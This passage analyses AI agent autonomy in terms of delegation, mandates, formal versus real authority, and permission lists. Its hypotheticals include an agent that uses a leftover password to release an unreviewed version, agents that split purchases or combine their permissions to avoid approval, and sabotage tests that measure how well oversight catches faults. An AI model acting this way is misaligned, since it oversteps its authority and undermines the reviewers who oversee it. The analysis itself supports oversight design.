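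Tomašev and colleagues also worry about agents that pass on any instruction that doesn't break a fixed rule. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. In a long chain, a small misunderstanding could then pass from agent to agent unquestioned. They want agents to challenge requests that are permitted but ambiguous, though they recognise that people who receive too many queries start approving them by habit.

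An agent's discretion may also change during a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats delegation as continuing throughout a workflow, with software narrowing an agent's authority each time the agent exercises that authority. A coding agent that was free to choose a database might still have to justify each later request for customer data.

### Vague instructions

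A manager tells the coordinating agent to sort out the login page. She may have decided that the agent is the best judge of what to do, or she may have been late for a meeting. The instruction is equally open in both cases, so on the simplest reading of the theory it leaves the agent the same discretion. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow for unwitting delegation, since they say that delegating a result always delegates at least one action, which the delegator may not know about.

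An agent has discretion over a choice if the manager would accept any of the options when asked. If she has a preference but neglected to state it, the agent has room to act, but she hasn't left the decision to it. Suppose her instruction doesn't say which function to rewrite first or whether the program may keep customers' passwords in memory for an hour. If the agent asked, she would say that the order didn't matter but that the program may not keep the passwords, so the agent has discretion only over the order. This test relies on facts about the manager that no log contains, and she may have no settled view until somebody asks her.

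*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions that meet four conditions, concerning meaning, evidence, procedure and institutional rules. Under its proposed rule, an agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and outside it either refers the matter to someone else or does nothing. Since an agent often can't be sure that an action meets the conditions, the rule requires more confidence for more serious actions.

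Suppose the agent is 95% sure of each of the four conditions, and the conditions are independent. It can then be only about 81% sure that all four hold. That might be enough to rearrange the login page but not to delete old accounts. Under this rule, an agent given a vaguer instruction must ask more often, because it is less sure what its principal meant. Vagueness therefore reduces what the agent may do alone, even though it would raise the agent's autonomy on a simple measure of openness.

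Sometimes a delegator is vague on purpose. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people instruct machine agents in tasks that rewarded cheating. People requested more cheating when they could set a high-level goal, or train the machine from examples, without telling it precisely what to do. In *Tempted to cheat*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview, Zoe Rahwan said participants were overwhelmingly honest when they had to act themselves, and more hesitant to cheat when they had to write explicit rules for it.

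A principal who sets a vague goal, hoping the machine will cheat, prefers one of the machine's options but would rather not say so. Her instruction looks open, but if the machine reliably infers what she wants, it has hardly more discretion than if she had ordered it to cheat.

### Agents that no one delegated to

Suppose the company goes out of business overnight, but its agents keep running on servers it has paid for until the end of the month. The coordinating agent continues to prepare releases, though nobody relies on it or checks its work. There is now no delegation from which to determine the agent's autonomy, unless we treat the defunct company's last instructions as still in force.

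*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classifies an agent as delegated while an operative mandate exists and as autonomous when none does. The coordinating agent therefore becomes autonomous when its mandate lapses, even if its behavior doesn't change. While the company existed, no amount of discretion could have made the agent autonomous under this definition. The classification depends on whether an agent answers to a principal, whereas Falcone and Castelfranchi compare how much discretion is left to agents that do.

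Agents with their own goals present a different difficulty. A painter who paints only for herself chooses her subjects, colours and hours, but none of this is discretion in the theory's sense, because nobody gave her the task. Her freedom is closer to what Castelfranchi earlier called motivational autonomy. Weak delegation, in which others rely on an agent without her knowledge, doesn't bring her within the theory either. Her neighbours may set their clocks by her daily walk, but they didn't give her the freedom to take it.

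## Autonomy as authority to act

Another alternative to counting help ties autonomy to authority, the recognised right to decide or act on a matter. The painter needs nobody's approval to start a picture, but an agent that works for a company usually needs approval for something, however much discretion it has over the rest.

### Ability, permission and authority

An agent has the ability to do something when it would succeed if it tried. It has permission when someone entitled to object lets it go ahead. It has authority over a matter when its decision settles that matter for others. A law clerk may write every word of a judgment, but the judgment binds nobody until the judge signs it. If the judge then tells the clerk to post it on the court's website, the clerk has permission to publish it but still has no authority to decide the case.

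In the software release, the coordinating agent has authority to assign work, so it can tell the coding agent to build a login page without anyone confirming the order. But the reviewer decides whether to release each version of the program, and the agent may publish only the versions she approves.

Even if the agents learned to do all the work, and to check it as well as the reviewer does, she would still decide whether to release it. She may not be able to write code, but she can stop the release by refusing to approve it.

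A computer's access settings allow or block an action whether or not the agent has the right to take it.

| Action by the coordinating agent | Is it able to? | Do the access settings let it? | Does it have the right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign the coding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write the code itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rent an extra test machine | Yes | No, because nobody updated its account | Yes |
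| Release a version without approval | Yes | Yes, because somebody left the publishing password in a shared file | No |

A blocked rental wastes an afternoon. The leftover password is more serious, because only the agent's own behaviour then prevents an unapproved release.

### Autonomy as the absence of a mandate

João Dias Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* defines autonomy solely by authority. An agent is autonomous if and only if no principal holds an operative mandate over it. Otherwise, it is delegated.

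The mandate is a record of what the agent may do for the principal, including its goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and other limits. A record counts as a mandate only if the principal created it by an act of authorisation, the agent's actions on the principal's behalf derive from it, and the principal can revoke it.

Whether an agent is autonomous doesn't depend on where its goals came from. If a man gives an agent a fortune and the goal of restoring old windmills, then signs away every right to direct it, the agent is autonomous, although the goal was his. If he keeps the right to cancel its purchases, the agent is delegated. Luck and his colleagues' test would give the same answer in both cases.

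Before applying this test, Ferreira asks whether a system is an agent at all. An agent must have standing aims, perceive its situation, weigh what matters in it, choose within limits and learn from the results. A thermostat doesn't qualify, but its set temperature still counts as a minimal mandate. It is therefore a "delegated system", which seems more sensible than calling it fully autonomous over a trivial job.

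The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. The test of its definitions is whether they sort cases in a way that helps people make decisions, because they can't be right or wrong the way a measurement can.

### Owners and principals

Ferreira distinguishes an agent's principal, who decides what it is entitled to do, from its owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. They are often the same party, but a software firm may own and run an agent whose principal is a customer. The firm can then switch the agent off if the customer stops paying, but has no right to tell it which program to release. The customer can withdraw the agent's authority at any time, but may have to ask the firm to stop it running.

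The distinction also determines who is responsible for the agent's behaviour. The principal is responsible while a mandate is in force, and the owner is responsible otherwise. In the earlier example, a company went out of business while its agents kept preparing releases. A liquidator who takes over the company's property becomes the coordinating agent's owner and is responsible for it, but he becomes its principal only if he authorises it to carry on. Ferreira wants every agent, including autonomous ones, to have an identifiable owner with an effective power to shut it down.

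An agent can therefore be autonomous in this sense and still depend on someone else to keep it running. For example, the owner of the windmill agent's servers could shut it down at any moment without ever having had authority over its purchases.

### The delegation graph

One can map who has authority over whom by drawing a graph in which the nodes are people, agents and tools, and each arrow is an act of delegation. Each delegation transfers goals, context, authority and accountability from one party to another. An agent is autonomous if no party that delegates to it retains authority.

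In the release, arrows run from the company to the coordinating agent and the reviewer, and from the coordinating agent to the coding and testing agents. All the agents are delegated. Replacing the reviewer with an agent would add one more delegated agent without changing the others' status.

An agent must not have more authority or discretion than the agent that delegates to it, but it can have more ability. The coding agent can program even though the coordinating agent can't. However, the coordinating agent must not give the coding agent the right to release code unless it has that right itself. A badly built system can break this rule, for example by giving a subagent the publishing password.

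When several parties set non-negotiable limits, an action is allowed only if all of them allow it. Suppose the company permits releases from Monday to Friday, and the firm that hosts the program forbids changes on Fridays. An approved version can then go out only from Monday to Thursday. If the parties instead have conflicting preferences, such as the company preferring releases early in the week and the hosting firm preferring them late, Ferreira holds that the agent must not silently choose a compromise, and that someone accountable must set a rule for resolving the conflict.

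### The car and the game player

On this account, a self-driving car is a delegated agent if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. The car may need no help along the way, but Ferreira treats that as operational self-sufficiency, which both autonomous and delegated agents can have.

An agent that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous. AlphaZero is also autonomous under Barber and Martin's definition, but for a different reason, because its designers have finished their part in choosing its goal and nobody has authority over how it plays.

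The verdict on the game player is less certain than the verdict on the car. Ferreira also holds that an owner who records an agent's goals, and keeps the authority to revoke or override them, is its principal. The researchers who train a game player can usually stop the training, change what counts as a win and start again. If they keep that authority, they seem much like the passenger who can change the destination. The game player is clearly autonomous only if the researchers set the goal at the start and then leave it alone, keeping only the power to switch the machine off.

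Even then, a program that can only place stones on a board counts as autonomous, while a car that takes people across a city does not. This classification would be useless as a guide to what a machine can do or how much harm it could cause. It works well for identifying whom to call when something goes wrong, which is the passenger or owner for the car's trip and the laboratory that owns the program for the board game.

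### Yes or no, where people want degrees

One coding agent asks for approval before it changes a line, and another runs a research project for a month and reports at the end. The definition classes both as delegated and allows no further comparison. Ferreira accepts that agency comes in degrees, depending on how fully a system has the elements that make it an agent, but denies that the difference between autonomous and delegated does. Similarly, a person is either employed or not, but knowing that someone is employed isn't enough to judge how autonomous they are, since some employees are closely supervised and others run a factory.

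Under this definition, an agent can also work for days with nobody watching and still not be autonomous. Suppose the company tells the coordinating agent on Monday to prepare a version, and nobody looks at its work until Friday. The agent counts as delegated all week. If its mandate had expired by mistake on Wednesday night, it would have become autonomous then, as the defunct company's agent did.

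A defender could compare the agent to a tenant whose lease has expired. The tenant lives as he did before, but his legal position has changed, and so has who may tell him to leave. This is a fair defence of tracking the mandate, but a weaker defence of the word "autonomous", because the tenant has lost his right to stay and gained no new rights.

An agent without a principal is autonomous in the sense that nobody has authority over it, but that doesn't give it authority to act. Once a company's authorisation for an agent to prepare releases has lapsed, the agent can't approve one on the company's behalf. An autonomous region is also free from outside control, but it has a recognised right to make its own rules, which the agent lacks.

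### Degrees of authority

One can measure degrees of autonomy by how much an agent may do without anyone's approval. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, define autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide on and execute actions independently. They point out that approval checkpoints can control how independently an agent acts. These checkpoints are part of the harness, the software that turns a language model's output into actions, so a company can widen or narrow an agent's scope without changing the model.

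Economists also divide authority by decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, give the example of a corporation whose directors have wide powers but whose shareholders keep the right to decide a few matters, such as mergers and the election of directors. An employee may likewise have an irrevocable contractual right to make one decision. If we apply Ferreira's test to each decision separately, she is free of any mandate for this one decision and delegated for the rest of her job, which answers much of the complaint about a yes or no answer.

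A single score is harder to get, because actions need weights just as tasks do. If the coordinating agent may take nine of a release's ten kinds of action without approval, it has 90% of the authority by a plain count. But if the tenth, the release itself, accounts for half of the harm the agents could do, the coordinating agent has only 50% when actions are weighted by harm.

A more cautious method adapts the stricter rule for ranking robots. It ranks one agent as having wider authority than another only if the first may do without approval everything the second may, and something more. This method needs no weights, but it leaves many pairs of agents unranked. For example, it does not rank an agent that may spend $1,000 but not contact customers against one that may contact customers but not spend anything.

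The scope of an agent's authority is also separate from its revocability. A company could let an agent take every action in a release without approval, yet still be able to withdraw that authority at any moment. It could also bind itself never to overrule another agent's choice of colours. The first agent has far more scope, but only the second has authority that the company can't revoke.

### Acting beyond authority

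Suppose the coordinating agent finds the publishing password and releases a version that nobody has reviewed. Nobody spends any time on the release, so the human-free share rises from 85% to 100%. In Barber and Martin's terms, the agent has also decided for itself a matter that the reviewer used to decide. But its authority hasn't changed. Its mandate is still in force, so it remains delegated, and it may take only the same actions without approval as before.

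An account based on authority thus gives no credit for disobedience, which seems right, but a measure of authority also fails to register the behaviour that would worry the company most. It needs a second measure, of how far the agent keeps to its authority. Ferreira proposes to multiply a score for the agent's capability by a penalty:

aligned score = capability score × exp(−β × total severity of violations)

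The severity of each violation runs from 0 to 1, and β sets how strict the evaluator is. With a capability score of 0.8 and two violations of severity 0.5, the aligned score is about 0.29 if β = 1 and about 0.72 if β = 0.1. The theory doesn't fix β or the severities, so two companies could compare scores only after agreeing on both. Breaking a limit the principal has marked as inviolable sets the score to zero.

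An agent can exceed its authority without breaking any rule it has adopted. For example, a company may ask for a version that is ready to release by Friday, and the agent may record its task as releasing the version by Friday. If the agent then releases it, it follows its own rules but breaks the company's. An agent that wrongly believes it needs approval to correct a spelling mistake, and corrects it anyway, breaks its own rule but not the company's. Ferreira counts both as violations but distinguishes them, which is useful because they need different remedies. The first agent needs a clearer mandate, while the second might not stop at a limit it believes in.

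Good results don't cancel a violation either. If the unreviewed version turns out to be excellent, the agent gets no credit for serving the company's purpose. The reviewer's authority would mean little if an agent could ignore it whenever it expected a good result.

Orders from other people don't necessarily extend an agent's authority. Ferreira counts a message as an instruction only if it comes from an authenticated source with authority over the agent, is addressed to the agent, and calls for action now. A web page that contains the words "publish immediately" fails the first condition. Even a genuine instruction has to stay within the agent's mandate, unless the principal issues it as an amendment.

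### A mandate that can be revoked only on paper

The reviewer may have the right to refuse a release but rarely be in a position to use it. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Shareholders have formal authority over a board that top executives may dominate, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

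In their model, a principal and an agent both try to find out which of several projects is best. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If she isn't and the agent is, she approves what the agent proposes, because she might choose something worse herself. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is:

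E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − cost of her effort

B is her profit from the project she likes best, and α is the average fraction of B she gets from the project the agent likes best. (1 − E)e is the probability that the agent's proposal determines which project is chosen.

Suppose the company's agents propose 20 versions an hour for its programs, and one reviewer approves them all. She needs 15 minutes to review and approve a version properly, so she examines four an hour and approves the other 16 at a glance. That makes E = 4/20 = 0.2. If the agents can identify the best version nine times out of ten, e = 0.9.

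| Who is informed | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer, whether or not the agent is | 0.2 | She decides |
| Only the agent | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | The agent's proposal goes through |
| Neither | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | Nothing goes out |

The agents decide 72% of the cases, although they have no formal right to decide any. If the company gave them that right, and both sides stayed as well informed as before, the agents would decide 90%. The formal right changes the outcome only when both sides are informed and disagree. The probability that both are informed is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

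Whether this should worry the company depends on α. If the version the agents prefer is worth 90% as much to the company as the best one, the expected profit before the cost of review is 0.2B + 0.72 × 0.9B, or about 0.85B, so approving well-aligned agents' proposals without scrutiny loses little. If their preferred version is worth half as much as the best one, the expected profit falls to 0.56B.

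The calculation rests on several assumptions. Each side learns everything or nothing, and one side's success doesn't affect the other's chances. Some projects are so bad that an uninformed party won't choose at random. The agent earns a fixed wage and doesn't respond to money, an assumption that fits a language model better than most employees. The principal must also expect to do at least as well by approving a proposal as by doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole show that her formal authority regains some force if one of the projects would seriously harm her, because she can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled that project out. This works only if she can verify the agent's information. For example, a reviewer could insist on tests she can rerun, because she can't verify a mere assurance that they passed.

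E and e aren't fixed in the model, because both sides choose how much effort to make. The agent tries less hard the more likely the principal is to overrule it. If the reviewer raised E to 0.5 and e stayed at 0.9, the agents would settle 45% of the cases, but in the model e would fall and they would settle fewer. This is a reason to interfere less with employees, and Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisation keeps its managers somewhat overloaded. It is far from clear that a coding agent would try less hard because someone reads its code. For such agents, e is better understood as ability, which removes the main reason to keep the reviewer overloaded.

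Urgency has a similar effect to overload. In another version of the model, the principal can investigate only after the agent has made its proposal, and she loses a day of sales for each day she investigates. The shorter the product's life, the sooner she gives up and approves. Fast agents can therefore gain real authority by bringing a deadline closer.

A principal may also know that something is wrong and still not act. Suppose the company lets agents release versions before the reviewer checks them. If withdrawing a version costs $5,000, she will leave a fault in place that costs $2,000, even though she has the right to withdraw the version. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. Revoking the agent's whole mandate could cost far more if nobody else at the company still knows how to prepare a release.

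In other cases, the principal can't control the agents that its decision needs to affect. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments that several organisations govern under common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company can withdraw its purchasing agent's mandate, but it can't stop another firm's agent from filling an order that the purchasing agent placed an hour earlier.

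Since the definition requires an operative mandate, Ferreira could answer that a power nobody can use isn't operative. Someone would then have to decide how much real control makes a mandate operative. A reviewer who examines every version clearly holds an operative mandate, unlike one who has lost her password. For a reviewer who examines a fifth of the versions, the yes-or-no answer would depend on the threshold chosen.

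The choice between formal and real authority affects who is held responsible. If the principal answers for the agent because she holds the mandate, it makes no difference how many versions she examined. Aghion and Tirole describe a growing view among legal specialists that liability should also reflect real authority, so that a parent company with a few subsidiaries would be more liable than one with many. If this view were applied to agents without further conditions, a company could reduce its liability by giving its reviewer more releases than she can read. Basing liability on formal authority avoids this, but sometimes blames people for decisions they had no realistic chance to change.

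### Permission lists, action limits and approval rights

Authority leaves fewer traces than work does, but companies can write it down. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes permission lists, which set out the actions that AI systems may take with each level of human approval or review, including none. It considers them one of the most feasible ways for an AI company to start tracking how automation affects oversight. For the coordinating agent, such a list might look like this:

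| Action | Approval needed | Who can give it |
|---|---|---|
| Assign work to subagents | None | – |
| Spend up to $50 on test machines | None | – |
| Spend more than $50 on test machines | Before the purchase | Engineering manager |
| Change the payment page | Not allowed | Nobody |
| Release a new version | Before the release | Reviewer |

The number of rows marked "none" roughly indicates the agent's scope, but changes in that number over time are more informative. If the release row changed from "before" to "none" in March, humans clearly lost control over the release that month, even if the reviewer had been approving everything at a glance since January.

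A list records which actions the agent is authorized to take, while its tools and access settings determine which actions are possible, known as its action space. A company can limit the action space directly by removing a tool or confining the agent to a sealed environment. Ferreira wants a check of this kind outside the learned part of the system, where training can't alter it. The agent could then learn to work better within its limits without learning to bypass them.

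Comparing the two records is more useful than keeping either alone. The agent could exceed its authority through any action that is technically possible but that it has no right to take. Because of the leftover password, an unapproved release is one such action. When the agent has a right to take an action but can't, as with renting the extra test machine, the only result is delay.

Approval rights need a separate record of who can refuse, who can revoke the mandate, and what happens if those people don't reply. Without these details, "reviewer approves" could mean either that a release waits for the reviewer or that it goes ahead after an hour without an objection.

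According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a company keeping these records would have to decide which actions to track, collect the permissions from its teams and update the list regularly. With coding agents, choosing the actions is the hard part. A single permission to run any code covers both correcting a comma and deleting a database, so listing it barely narrows down what the agent may do.

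### What the records miss

A permission list would be the same whether a reviewer reads every line or approves in two seconds. It may even go out of date within a session, since users of coding agents can often switch to automatic approval. The list shows formal authority, but assessing real authority requires estimating E.

Other measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* could help with this. One is a survey that asks, for each important decision, whether people adopted an AI system's recommendation without significant changes. Another tracks how each piece of AI-generated work was reviewed and which defects were found later. The most direct is an experiment in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage its work in a test environment and measures how often the company's oversight catches the attempt. If the reviewer catches four of 20 planted faults, an E of about 0.2 is a reasonable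 first estimate, though she may be more alert in a test than in her usual work.

Counting refusals is an unreliable way to measure real authority because, as Aghion and Tirole warn, agents who expect a refusal don't make the proposal. If the reviewer has refused two versions out of 200, she may be approving whatever she gets, or the coordinating agent may have learned what she objects to and stopped proposing it. In the second case, her preferences determine nearly every release. To tell the two cases apart, one could check whose preferences the released versions serve when the reviewer's and the agent's differ, or let the agent propose some versions that it would normally hold back.

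Lists also treat actions one at a time. An agent that may spend $50 without approval can make four $50 purchases, although a single $200 purchase would need the manager's approval. Two agents can also do together what neither may do alone. If one may prepare a file for publication and the other may publish whatever is in a certain folder, the file can be published without anyone having decided to release it, even though both agents act within their permissions.
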